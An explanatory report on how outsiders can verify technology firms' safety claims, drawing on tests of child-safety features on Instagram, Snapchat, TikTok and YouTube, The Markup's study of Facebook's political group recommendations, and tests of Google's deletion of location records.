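# How to check the safety claims technology firms make before deployment

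## What a safety announcement claims and how it can be checked

A safety claim is a firm's public statement that a feature, practice or resource protects people or will protect them. Social media companies make such claims about messaging limits for teenagers, phone makers about private photographs, and AI developers about the tests they run before releasing a model. Firms often make these claims before they release the product. People outside the firm cannot check such a pre-deployment claim until they can try what it describes, and what they can check depends heavily on its wording.

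Safety announcements are often loosely worded. For *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026) read 352 press releases and help pages that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta (the owner of Instagram and Facebook) published between 2019 and 2024. In 2024 Meta described its filter for nude images in messages as "rolling out globally", but a later page included the warning that it "may not be available in your location right now". The researchers did not test any features, and two of them are expert witnesses for plaintiffs suing some of these companies, but anyone can check the quotations.

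Firms have ordinary reasons to announce early, such as releasing features in stages and giving parents notice of a change, but they also have political ones. Meta announced Instagram Teen Accounts, default protections for teenage users, in September 2024, just before a US House of Representatives hearing on a child-safety bill. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), by the advocacy group Fairplay, called the timing "almost certainly not coincidental", but this is a guess about motive from a group that wants the bill passed. The evidence on Snap is firmer. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites an internal document that gives the initial goal of Family Center, Snapchat's parental-control tool, as a feature "we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to". A firm gets that benefit on the day of the announcement, while the losses come later, when the feature slows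 sign-ups or cuts the time people spend in the app. Competitors that skip the investment have no equivalent losses, as the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, points out.

### Four questions

A feature has shipped only when everyone the firm promised it to can use it. In 2024 Meta described Teen Accounts as active "in some locations", with the full rollout to follow in early 2025, so teenagers elsewhere did not yet have the protections it had announced.

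A separate check is whether the feature works as the announcement described, under the conditions it stated. Those conditions can change. In 2021 TikTok made accounts private by default for users aged 13 to 15. By 2025, according to its pages, the default covered everyone under 18, and Ma and colleagues found no notice of the change. Someone testing a 17-year-old's account has to know which version of the rule applied on the day of the test.

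A feature can work exactly as the firm said and still change little, so effectiveness, meaning a reduction in the harm the feature was meant to reduce, needs its own evidence. *Measuring Risk*, an earlier report on TikTok and Meta by Chapman and Steinberg (2026), drew on internal figures that the plaintiffs' experts had quoted in US lawsuits. TikTok switched on its daily screen-time reminder by default in 2023, and adoption was 77 to 91 per cent between January 2024 and January 2025. Yet when TikTok ran A/B tests comparing users who had its screen-time tools with users who did not, minors' use fell by only about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Users whom the company judged to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day. TikTok's leadership had initially required that the tools cut use by no more than 5 per cent, which left little room for a larger effect. The defendants reply that they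 have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Even if these figures are accurate, a 10-minute reduction could be a failure or a modest success depending on what the reminder was for, and readers cannot tell which from an announcement that names no target.

There is even less evidence about parental controls in general. The California State Assembly paper cites a research review that found only one study comparing children's online experiences before and after their parents began using such controls. That study found no effect, but a single study doesn't prove that the controls fail.

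The fourth question is whether the feature still exists a year later. The choice of a year is arbitrary, but a later check is necessary because a firm can announce a feature and then withdraw it without saying so. In 2025, testers for the Fairplay report tried 47 Instagram safety features from Meta's own list. They could not trigger nine of them and concluded that Meta had apparently discontinued those nine.

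### Features, conduct and resources

Those questions are easiest to apply to a promised feature. Checking whether the firm kept its promise requires a working product and a test of it. Checking whether the feature is effective also requires data on what happened to the people who used it.

Promises about conduct are harder to check. Suppose a firm says it will not use customers' photographs to train its software. One document or confirmed case can prove that the firm broke its promise, but an outsider would need the firm's logs, records and staff accounts to show that it kept the promise over the whole period. Some promises about conduct are easier to check because the conduct is public. After press coverage of the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material on Instagram, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said the company was "committed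 to publicly sharing what we learn". Anyone can check whether the company published its findings, and Fairplay, whose report had the support of a foundation in Russell's name, writes that Meta never did.

A promise of resources commits the firm to a sum of money, a number of staff or a share of its computing power. Checking it requires the firm's ledgers, or an auditor's review of them, rather than test accounts. Even with those records, a reviewer can tell whether the firm kept its promise only if the promise specified a total, a period and what counts toward the total. A pledge to "spend $50 million on child safety", for example, might mean new money or the salaries of people already on the payroll.

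### What outsiders can see

**Public documents** (announcements, help pages, policies and reports required by law) are the shallowest level of access. They show what the firm promised, when it did so, and whether the wording later changed. They also allow disclosure-based scoring, in which a grader marks a firm on what it has published without testing whether it is true. They seldom show how well a safety measure works. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a yearly assessment of the risks they create. In its 2025 assessment, TikTok reported that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered hashtags or keywords, but a reader cannot tell whether the filter works without knowing how many users tried to use it or what appeared in their feeds afterwards. Snap's assessment omits how many teenagers or parents use Family Center. According to a plaintiffs' filing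 that Chapman and Steinberg cite, fewer than 0.33 per cent of Snapchat's teenage users had enrolled, but the filing gives no dates and the exhibit behind the figure remains under seal. Formal review does not necessarily provide the missing evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) records that neither TikTok's risk assessment nor the audit of it considered whether the screen-time tools were effective.

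**Test accounts**, also called sock puppets, let an outside researcher try the product by registering as, say, a 14-year-old, following a script and recording what the app does. This is the natural way to check whether a feature has shipped and works as described, because the researcher controls the conditions and can repeat them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that researchers can also use the method to check compliance with the Digital Services Act independently. The method reveals little about why a system behaves as it does, a limit that *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) attributes to nearly all outside methods. It also doesn't show how often real people run into a problem. When The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Instagram had recommended sexual videos to its teenage test accounts, Meta dismissed the work as "an artificial experiment". That objection has force against an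 estimate of how much such material teenagers usually see, but it is much weaker when the test is of an absolute claim, which a single counterexample under realistic settings can disprove. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts run by AI agents, which behave more like real users because they reason about each item before acting. Building a representative sample remains difficult for any outside test.

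**Data-donation panels** use real users instead of imitation ones. Volunteers hand over account exports, install a browser extension that records what they see, or send screenshots. *FairFare* (2025), a tool for collecting ride records from drivers, is one example. Because the behaviour is real, a panel can provide some evidence of how often something happens. But researchers have less control, and cannot arrange for an adult stranger to write to a volunteer's child. Volunteers may also differ from other people, and material that a platform deletes before collection is missing from the data, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) warns.

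With **researcher data access**, the platform supplies the data, usually through an interface that approved researchers can query. This can cover far more posts and accounts than any panel, but the firm decides what the interface returns, so researchers have to check the results against what users actually see. *FairFare* also describes platforms raising prices and banning researchers' accounts.

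**Internal records** usually hold the evidence on whether a safety feature works, because firms run experiments on their own features. One undated TikTok study found that 91 per cent of users watched less than five seconds of the videos that urged them to take a break, which test accounts could not have shown. Such records mostly reach the public through lawsuits, regulators and whistleblowers, which biases the selection. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents released so far largely support the plaintiffs' arguments, that many figures are undated, and that some predate the features now in use.

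**Access to staff and systems** allows the deepest check, because the assessor can ask follow-up questions. Strictly, an audit is an examination against stated criteria by an outsider who sees internal evidence, so it requires either this access or internal records, although researchers often use the word for work done through test accounts too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four grades of assurance for AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend weeks or a few months querying versions of a model, reading documents the company provides and interviewing key staff about governance. At the grade called "high assurance", auditors work for several years, inspect the model's internals and have authority to examine any area of concern. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that where a company restricts access, even its own auditors can judge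 only what a policy intends, not whether it works.

Deeper access is not better for every purpose. Outside researchers and ordinary users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled testing, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees everything. An auditor with all the policy documents could easily miss a broken messaging filter that someone with two test accounts would find in minutes.

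### One announcement taken apart

Suppose a social network announces, "Adults will not be able to message teenagers who do not follow them." A parent would probably take this one sentence to promise most of the following.

| Testable statement | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The limit covers every teenage account, old and new, in every country | Test accounts in several countries, some of them older than the launch; the firm's rollout records for the rest |
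| An adult cannot open a conversation with a teenager who does not follow that adult | An adult and a teenage test account that try every route, including group chats and replies to videos |
| The limit also closes conversations that began earlier | Pairs of test accounts that exchanged messages before the launch |
| A teenager cannot switch the limit off alone | Attempts from a teenage test account, with and without a linked parent |
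| The firm can tell adults from teenagers | Internal estimates of how many users give a false age; test accounts show only how the app treats a stated age |
| Teenagers receive fewer unwanted approaches from adults | Surveys or a donation panel, before and after; the firm's own experiments |
| All of this still holds a year later | The same tests on the current version of the app |

Only the second row is close to what the firm said. The row on age is easy to overlook but may matter most, because a rule about teenagers doesn't protect a child who has registered as an adult. In a 2025 survey that the California State Assembly paper cites, 63.8 per cent of participants under 13 reported using social media, although 13 is the minimum age on the main platforms.

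In 2021 Instagram announced that adults could no longer send messages to under-18s who did not follow them. In March 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, found that his adult test accounts could do so. When he and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy repeated the test in June and July, the block held. Whether Meta was keeping its promise in 2025 therefore depends on the month. The tests cannot show whether the block had been missing for four years or had failed a week before the March test, though Meta's engineering records might. In the summer tests, teenagers could still start conversations with adults who did not follow them. Instagram also still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and those adults could message any teenager who did. Neither finding contradicts the announcement as worded, but both bear on whether the rule protects anyone. Meta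 disputed the wider report, telling the BBC that it misstated how the company's safety tools work (*Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*).

### Why there is no overall rate of kept promises

Nobody can calculate what share of their safety promises firms keep, partly because nobody keeps a register of the promises. Ma and colleagues had to build their own list. They scraped 1,952 press releases and 376 help pages from company newsrooms and help centres, and dated many of the help pages by their first appearance in the Internet Archive. After filtering for relevance and following links, they had the 352 texts, which cover four companies and one subject and exclude advertisements, messages inside the apps and reports to regulators. The team suggests that regulators could require platforms to report where, when and to whom each feature is available. This is one of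 several proposed reporting rules that would make a register possible.

Even a complete list would need a rule for what counts as one item. Ma and colleagues began with 124 descriptions of features and merged them into 30 types, and either number could serve as the denominator. Meta's list of Instagram safety tools has 53 entries, but the entries are press releases, and several announce changes to a tool that another entry already covers.

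The choice of what to test can also affect the failure rate. The Fairplay report left out only six of the 53 entries, four because they were not mainly about safety and two for reasons of method. But it had already narrowed the selection more by choosing a company under suspicion and testing only features that a user can reach and a tester can observe. This excludes background systems and nearly all promises about conduct or spending. Choosing a suspect company probably raises the failure rate, but it is unclear how including the missing promises would change it.

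The two studies also graded features differently. Fairplay's testers gave their worst mark to any feature they could evade in under three minutes, whether or not Meta had claimed that it would resist evasion, and 30 of 47 failed. In *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, New York University's Cybersafety Research Center asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, and 51 of 86 failed. Duffy reported in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed this result. The two failure rates, 64 and 59 per cent, measure different things, so averaging them would not show how often companies break their promises, even on child safety.

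## Child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube

The two studies behind those failure rates are the largest tests so far of child-safety features that social media companies have announced. The studies are not independent of each other, because Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, worked on both, and the Heat Initiative, a nonprofit that presses technology companies to protect children from sexual exploitation online, supported both.

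### How the Instagram test worked

Béjar began testing Instagram's safety tools in early 2025 so that he could describe them accurately to regulators. He soon found problems with most of them, he said in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*. He turned to Edelson, who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, for her experience in security research. He also brought in Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation because he believes only regulation will make the apps safer.

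The team's method, scenario testing, comes from security engineering. They took their list of features and their standard for judging each one from Meta's announcements.

The testers then set up three kinds of test account. The teenage accounts kept every default setting, and the testers used them right after creating them and again two weeks later. The second kind represented a supervising parent. The third imitated people trying to contact or harass a teenager, including adults and other teenagers, followers and strangers.

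For each feature, the team wrote a scenario that stated when the feature should activate, for which account, and what the user should see. In some scenarios, the teenager used the app normally. In others, the teenager or an outsider tried to get around a restriction on the teenager's account. The testers ran the scenarios on iPhones in March 2025 and again in June and July. They recorded their screens and repeated some trials to check whether the results were consistent.

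Finally, they rated each feature red, yellow or green. A feature was red if Meta had removed it, or if someone could evade it by accident or with less than three minutes of effort. It was yellow if it worked as described but had at least one limitation: users had to find it and turn it on, it reduced harm without preventing it, or it did nothing for the safety of the wider community. It was green if it worked as described and had none of these limitations.

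Fairplay gives these results by type of feature:

| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Fairplay concludes that only one in five of the tools works "effectively and as described", but this counts only the tools rated green. Under the rubric's definition, tools rated yellow also work as described, which brings the total to 17 of 47, or 36 per cent. The share could be higher, because features that matched their announcements could have failed under the three-minute rule.

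The 47 marks also overlap. Six of the items are filters or warnings for abusive language, two concern the same limit on messages from adults, and one is the announcement that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union, which introduced no new feature. So one weakness, such as a filter that misses altered spellings, could lead to several red marks. Fairplay's explanation of the red marks (nine features that never appeared and 20 that were easy to evade) accounts for only 29 of the 30. The activity dashboard, which shows users how long they spend on Instagram, seems to have received a green mark although users have to turn it on themselves. These problems are too small to overturn the result, but they are a reason not to treat 64 per cent as a precise measurement.

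Some of the red marks involved no judgement about strictness. In 2021 Instagram announced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling, and said it would prompt teenagers to switch it on. The testers watched short videos for up to 75 minutes at a stretch without seeing a prompt, and found no such option in the settings. Another 2021 feature let users hide the number of likes and views on their posts. Meta later replaced the option to hide views with one to hide shares, without announcing the change.

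### The test of four platforms

*Broken, Buried, or Missing*, published in June 2026, tested 86 features on four platforms. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically reach it.

*A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian article, gives the fullest description of the set-up. The testers worked from December 2025 to June 2026 on up-to-date iPhones and Android phones. They used accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17, adult accounts with stated ages over 25, and one TikTok account registered to a child under 13. They tried only what a child or an adult stranger could do through the ordinary menus, without modifying the apps or using outside hacking tools.

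Thirty-five features passed and 51 failed. Of those that failed, nine were "missing", meaning that the testers followed the company's description and still could not make the feature appear. Another 34 were "broken", meaning that the feature existed but didn't give the protection the company had advertised, or was trivially easy to get around. Twelve of those 34 were also "buried" so deep in the settings that the testers thought no ordinary child would reach them. The remaining eight worked but were buried.

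| Platform | Tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| All | 86 | 51 | 59% |

Horváth warns against reading these figures as a safety ranking. Snapchat had only 11 tested features, so one different verdict would change its rate by nine percentage points. The number of features tested also depends on how many each company has announced, so a company that announces few features has few that can fail.

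Results also varied by type of feature. Every tool meant to govern how users treat one another, such as a warning before posting an insult, failed on all four platforms, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. About one in three of the tools meant to limit compulsive use worked.

### Search filters for self-harm and eating disorders

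All four companies say they stop teenagers from searching for dangerous material and direct them to sources of help. Many of their search filters use a list of blocked terms. If a search matches a term on the list, the app withholds the results and shows a helpline or similar resource.

A search filter may miss a term that is one letter off, and the testers got past the filters on TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram by slightly changing their search terms. In the 2025 test, Instagram blocked some terms in English but not in Spanish. A teenager could also get past Instagram's filter without meaning to, because autocomplete suggested accounts and search terms as they typed. In the 2026 test, it suggested deliberate misspellings of the kind that people who share this material use to avoid moderation.

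In one 2025 trial, Meta's AI assistant recognised that a misspelled search was about self-harm, but the results on the same screen still recommended accounts with self-harm content. So Meta had software in the app that could recognise such a search, but the search filter evidently did not act on it. Béjar told Hendrix that Google's search engine handles such searches much better, even when the wording is inventive.

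TikTok's filter failed in another way. After a teenage account searched for material on eating disorders and self-harm, the app suggested further searches, including "how to pretend to eat your food". A filter that checks only what the user types can't block these suggestions.

YouTube's search restriction passed, but the screen directing users to help failed because a child could click past it. YouTube replied to Duffy that a teenager who does so still sees only videos rated safe for that age group. If that is right, the failure means a child may not get help, but it is little evidence of what the child can watch.

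### Adult strangers on Snapchat

Snap said in 2023 that a teenager would appear in another user's search results or friend suggestions only if the two had several friends in common. In 2025 it announced further protections to help keep strangers from finding younger users' profiles.

Using an adult Snapchat account, the researchers found a teenage test account by searching for its username, then sent it a friend request and messages. When they used the teenage account to accept the request, they could read every message the adult account had already sent, and no warning appeared. Snapchat also frequently suggested strangers to the teenage accounts.

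Reporters at The New York Times got the same results nearly a month after the researchers told Snap about the problem, according to *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times story. A Snap spokesperson responded that the researchers were deliberately trying to bypass safeguards and did not represent typical users, and that the app warns teenagers when someone outside their network tries to contact them.

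The first part of that answer is weak because typing a username into a search box is an ordinary use of the app. An adult has to know the username, which limits how many strangers could do this. But Snap's 2023 statement covered search results and, at least in the wording the newspaper quotes, mentioned no exception for exact usernames, so one search was enough to contradict it.

### TikTok's version for children under 13

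A child who gives an age under 13 when joining TikTok enters a separate version of the app, TikTok for Younger Users, which shows curated videos and has no search, comments or messaging. The child can't register again on the same device with an older birth date. The testers counted this as a success.

It worked because TikTok had removed the risky functions. A message filter works only if it recognises harmful messages, and a privacy setting works only if the child finds it. Removing messaging avoids both problems. Instagram's practice of making new teenage accounts private passed for a related reason, because it protects children without requiring them to make a decision. Edelson's main lesson from the study was that "making safety the default" works very well.

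The grading itself accounts for part of that advantage. The 2025 rubric reserved green for features that were already switched on, and a default can hardly be "buried" because nobody has to look for it. Even so, Instagram's search filters and its limits on sensitive content were both on by default in 2025 and still got red marks. The features that did best removed a function or closed off an account, and did not depend on software to tell harmful material from harmless.

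This kind of protection has drawbacks. Teenagers may want public accounts so that more people see their posts, and an app without messaging is less useful to them. TikTok for Younger Users also does not cover any child who gives a false age when first asked. Research summarised in LSE's *more work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted from protective defaults towards tools that users must operate, such as parental controls.

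### What the wording leaves open

Both tests required turning a company's announcement into something that could pass or fail, and the announcements often made this difficult. Ma and colleagues grouped the platforms' claims into seven areas of risk and catalogued the features meant to address each. Their study records how the companies present their protections as a whole, which a test cannot do. The Fairplay report took one of the study's categories, "circulation", for material that is harmless where it was first shared but harmful where the app later spreads it. For example, the app might show a gymnastics team's photographs to adults with no connection to the team.

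Lexie Matsumoto, a graduate student at New York University who co-wrote the 2026 study, told The New York Times that companies write "We make it difficult" without describing the measures they mean. No single test can prove such a sentence false, because it doesn't say how difficult, or for whom. Testers have to choose a threshold, such as three minutes of effort, and the company can then object that it never promised to meet that threshold. Vague wording therefore protects the company both when parents read the claim and when researchers test it.

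Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all show teenagers a reminder after they have been scrolling for a set time, and all three let them dismiss it. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, TikTok makes them wait five seconds first. When teenagers reach YouTube's limit on short videos, they can press a button to ignore it for the day or follow a link to change it. Researchers called this a "failure by design". Meta and YouTube said that the reminders work as intended and that teenagers cannot dismiss limits set by their parents.

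Both sides can be right, because a feature can ship and work as described without being effective. When Meta launched Teen Accounts, it promised a notification telling teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes. A notification with a snooze button fits that description, but a parent who took it for a limit would be disappointed.

### The companies' replies

Meta has been the most combative. According to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, Meta wrote after the 2025 report that it had placed hundreds of millions of teenagers in Teen Accounts. This is evidence that Meta released the accounts, but not that their protections work. In 2026 a spokesperson called the second study "fundamentally flawed" and said that in most cases it either misrepresented the features or gave no evidence. The spokesperson also said that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content,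 get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. The spokesperson gave no figures for these effects, and test accounts cannot measure them.

When one teenage account insulted another, the prompt that asks users to reconsider a hurtful comment did not appear, so the testers marked it as missing. Meta objected that the prompt is not meant to appear when the two users follow each other. If the announcement left out that exception, the feature failed to match its description, but the fault was in the description, not the software. The 2025 testers had a similar result with a comment that Meta had used as an example when it announced the prompt.

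Meta also said the testers might not have seen warning screens over sensitive posts because no sensitive posts came up. This is a fair objection to any verdict that a feature is "missing". To answer it, the testers would have to show that something happened that should have triggered the feature, which is easy for a comment they wrote themselves and much harder for a post that an algorithm chooses.

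TikTok said that its teenage accounts come with more than 50 safety features and settings already turned on, and that an internal review had confirmed "these features are working as intended". In its statement, TikTok did not explain how it did the review or what it found, so outsiders can't compare the review with the researchers' recordings.

YouTube pointed to its parental controls and said that 84 per cent of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence. That figure does not measure children's exposure, and it leaves out parents who never tried the tools. YouTube does have a point about the scope of the 2026 study, which tested no feature that requires a linked parent account.

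The 2025 study tested Instagram's parental controls and found that changing a protected setting required a parent's approval, as Meta had promised. But parents saw only the topics their child had picked from a list. Nothing showed them that the app had also been recommending violent and self-harm material to the same account.

### Strict grades, campaigners and small samples

The objection that the researchers graded too strictly is partly right. If the eight features whose only fault in the 2026 study was being hard to find count as working, the failures fall from 51 to 43, half of the total. Some of those 43 would pass under a more lenient definition of "trivial to evade", but the nine that never appeared would fail under any looser standard.

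Both studies relied on the testers' own judgement of whether a setting was "buried", but testers could support that judgement with counts. On Instagram in 2025, a teenager who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to work through 50 switches on ten screens, which few people would call accessible. For harder cases, such as a useful setting three menus down, researchers could ask a group of real teenagers to find the setting and report how many managed it.

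Several of the people and groups involved also campaign against the companies. Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation want stricter laws, and Béjar is a whistleblower who has testified against Meta. Cybersecurity for Democracy says it endorses no legislation and did not write the 2025 report's calls for it. Responding to another Heat Initiative report, Snap pointed out that the group's stated mission includes "catalyzing" lawsuits against technology companies. Edelson regards the accuracy of safety claims as a consumer-protection question that the courts will have to consider.

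These commitments are more likely to affect the choice of features and the pass mark than what a screen recording shows. Anyone with two phones can also check the observations, and The New York Times reproduced many of those in the 2026 study. News coverage has sometimes overstated the evidence. Engadget had to remove a passage from *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* that implied an Instagram contact restriction had failed, when the study said the feature was working as intended.

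The companies have a stronger case when they say that test accounts do not represent ordinary use. The 2025 report does not itself estimate how common the problems are, but it cites earlier work by the Molly Rose Foundation in which 97 per cent of the videos recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful, especially when watched in large amounts. Because that figure comes from one account, it does not show what 15-year-old girls in general are recommended.

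Surveys are better suited than test accounts to showing what children usually see. After Babel's *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?* reports that 51 per cent of children aged 10 to 17 said Snapchat's friend suggestions had included people they did not know in real life. Of that group, 35 per cent believed that the suggested person was an adult. Children can only guess at a stranger's age, and the Heat Initiative also ran the test that accompanied this survey. Still, the survey suggests that the testers' accounts were not unusual in being recommended strangers.

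### What changed after the tests

Adults could open a private chat with a teenager on Instagram by replying to the teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta had closed this gap by April 2025, according to the detailed results in the Fairplay report, but it left existing chats in place, and the testers saw no safety notice in them. The testers could not trigger a warning about offensive captions in March. The warning appeared in July, but changing a few letters was enough to avoid it.

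Other repairs covered only the exact example someone had reported. In 2018 the BBC showed that users could get around Instagram's block on a hashtag linked to eating disorders. Seven years later the full hashtag was blocked, but typing part of it brought up alternatives that led to similar material.

TikTok's 2026 fix was also partial. By late June, the harmful search suggestions no longer appeared on a New York Times reporter's test account, according to The Star. But after a few searches about dieting, the page of suggested posts filled with images of young women showing off their collarbones and congratulating themselves on not eating.

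In October 2025, a few weeks after the Fairplay report, Meta also responded to the pressure by promising that teenagers would by default see content comparable to a film rated PG-13, the American rating that advises parental caution for children under 13. It said parental controls for its AI chatbots would arrive early the next year. Edelson objected that Meta had given parents no way to know whether the changes would work. Béjar doubted that the film standard suited the problem. Much of the eating-disorder material he had seen, such as recipes and people talking about their bodies, already seemed to him to be PG-13, so Meta could apply the new rule perfectly and still leave that material in teenagers' feeds.

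## Facebook's political groups and Google's location records

Promises about conduct are harder to check than promises about features. Outsiders still managed to check Facebook's promise to stop recommending political groups and Google's promise to delete records of visits to abortion clinics.

### What Facebook promised

In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate hearing under oath that the company had stopped suggesting that users join groups about politics or social issues. Facebook's internal research had found that 64 per cent of new members of extremist groups joined because of the company's suggestions, according to *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom The Markup. Facebook repeated the claim that it had stopped on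 11 January 2021, five days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

On 27 January Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook planned to keep political groups out of its recommendations for the long term, according to a transcript from Rev (2021). The next day Ed Markey, a senator who had questioned Zuckerberg in October, welcomed this in *Senator Markey Statement on Facebook Announcement* (2021) as a pledge to stop recommending them "permanently", a stronger commitment than Zuckerberg's wording.

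### The Citizen Browser panel

Facebook published no data on which groups it recommended to whom, and each user saw different suggestions. To see them, The Markup paid Facebook users across the United States to let a program copy what the site showed them. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes this data-donation panel, called Citizen Browser.

A survey company invited a representative sample of American adults. To take part, people needed a desktop or laptop computer, the Chrome browser and an active Facebook account, and had to trust an outside program with that account. About 95 per cent of those invited never completed registration.

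Panelists installed the program and signed in to Facebook through it. One to three times a day, the program automatically opened four Facebook pages, including the home feed and the page that suggests groups, and saved the code and a screenshot of each. Software then removed names, photographs, comments and messages before anyone at The Markup saw the data, and deleted the originals after a month. Panelists also gave their age, race, education, location and 2020 vote so that reporters could compare what Facebook showed different kinds of people.

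The panel was not representative of the US population. Of its members in December 2020, 28 per cent had voted for Donald Trump, who won 47 per cent of the popular vote. About 6 per cent were Hispanic or Latino, against 16 per cent nationally. These gaps would distort any estimate of how many Americans Facebook was steering towards political groups. They matter much less for testing Zuckerberg's claim, because it allowed no exceptions.

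### What the panel found

In the first round, covering December 2020, The Markup ranked the groups that Facebook had recommended to The Markup's panel of about 1,900 people. To decide which groups were political, reporters read each group's name, description and rules. If they could get into a group, they also read its recent posts, looking for mentions of politicians, political commentators, movements, parties or ideologies. Twelve of the top 100 groups were political.

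The panel's 508 Trump voters got the most political group suggestions. Almost a quarter of the top 100 groups suggested to them were political, including five of the top ten. Facebook suggested a group called "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024" to 19 per cent of them, or about 97 people. That group's administrator posted an event called "#StormTheCapitol" on 30 December. Political suggestions continued in January, even after Facebook had restated its promise.

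Some of the classifications are debatable. Reporters counted a fan group for John Oliver's television programme as political, and the administrator of a Rudy Giuliani fan group denied that hers was. But the administrators of the Owens group told The Markup that they considered it political, and "Joe BIDEN POTUS 46 Official" seems clearly political too. Leaving out the doubtful cases would lower the count, but Facebook's claim would still be false.

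Recommendations for political groups then fell sharply but did not stop. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) covers a second round, from 1 February to 1 June, with 2,315 panelists. Only one of the top 100 groups in that round was political.

Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 groups to the panel in those four months, too many to read, so The Markup searched their names for the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, "Democrat" and "Republican", and removed false matches by hand. Facebook had recommended at least one of the remaining groups to just under a third of panelists. The true share who were recommended political groups was probably higher, since the keywords would have missed "Tucker Carlson Fox News", one of the most common political groups in the first round.

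Facebook replied that the groups The Markup had flagged were only 0.2 per cent of all those recommended to the panel. Both figures can be right. The 2,315 people on the panel were shown 460,000 groups, or about 200 each. If each suggestion had a 0.2 per cent chance of being political, a person shown 200 would have about a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). The second round would have supported a claim that Facebook had greatly reduced its recommendations of political groups, but Zuckerberg had promised to stop them.

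### Why Facebook's filter failed

The panel could not show why these groups kept appearing. In February 2021 Facebook told Markey that the cause was "technical issues". A fuller explanation emerged that October, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to Congress. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes two causes.

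Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but some of its recommendation systems used stored copies that were refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours, so they could keep recommending a group for a day or two after Facebook had listed it. Facebook also judged each group only by its last seven days of content. A group that went a week without political posts came off the list, and Facebook could recommend it again. Employees recorded a "12% churn" in the list, and this turnover accounted for almost 90 per cent of the political group recommendations they found users had seen.

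Those counts used Facebook's own definition of a political group, so the failure did not depend on how The Markup had classified fan clubs. According to the documents, a Facebook team began investigating on the day the first story appeared, and six days later an employee called the problem "mitigated". The timing suggests Facebook had not been checking whether its chief executive's sworn statement was true.

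### Google's promise to delete location records

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and phone location records could then be used as evidence in states that banned abortion. On 1 July, in *Protecting people's privacy on health topics* (2022), Google promised to change Location History, an optional setting that stores where a user's devices have been. If Google's systems identified a visit to an abortion clinic, a domestic violence shelter, an addiction treatment centre or a similar place, it would delete the entry "soon after" the visit. The change would take effect "in the coming weeks".

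The wording left "soon" undefined and made deletion depend on Google recognising the visit. It also did not cover searches for a clinic in Google Maps.

Accountable Tech, which campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, started testing within weeks. Its *Post-Roe, Google's Data Collection and Policies Could Endanger Those Seeking Abortions* (2022) describes three trips. In August a staff member took a new Android phone, with a new account and default settings, from Cleveland to a Planned Parenthood clinic in Pittsburgh. More than 30 days later, the account still contained the search for the clinic. But Location History is off by default, so this trip did not test the promise. In October the group switched the setting on and travelled to two clinics in Los Angeles. Google kept both routes, although neither record gave a clinic's exact address.

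In its next test, in March 2023, the group took two iPhones and an Android phone on a trip to a clinic in Washington, DC, while NBC News filmed. Eighteen days later, Google still had the searches and a detailed record of the journey, according to Accountable Tech's *Despite Promises, Google Continues to Track and Retain Location Data* (2023). The Washington Post then sent its own reporter to clinics in California and Florida. It found that Google did not delete the visits "in any consistent way", according to *Google found to inconsistently delete location data for abortion clinic visits*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

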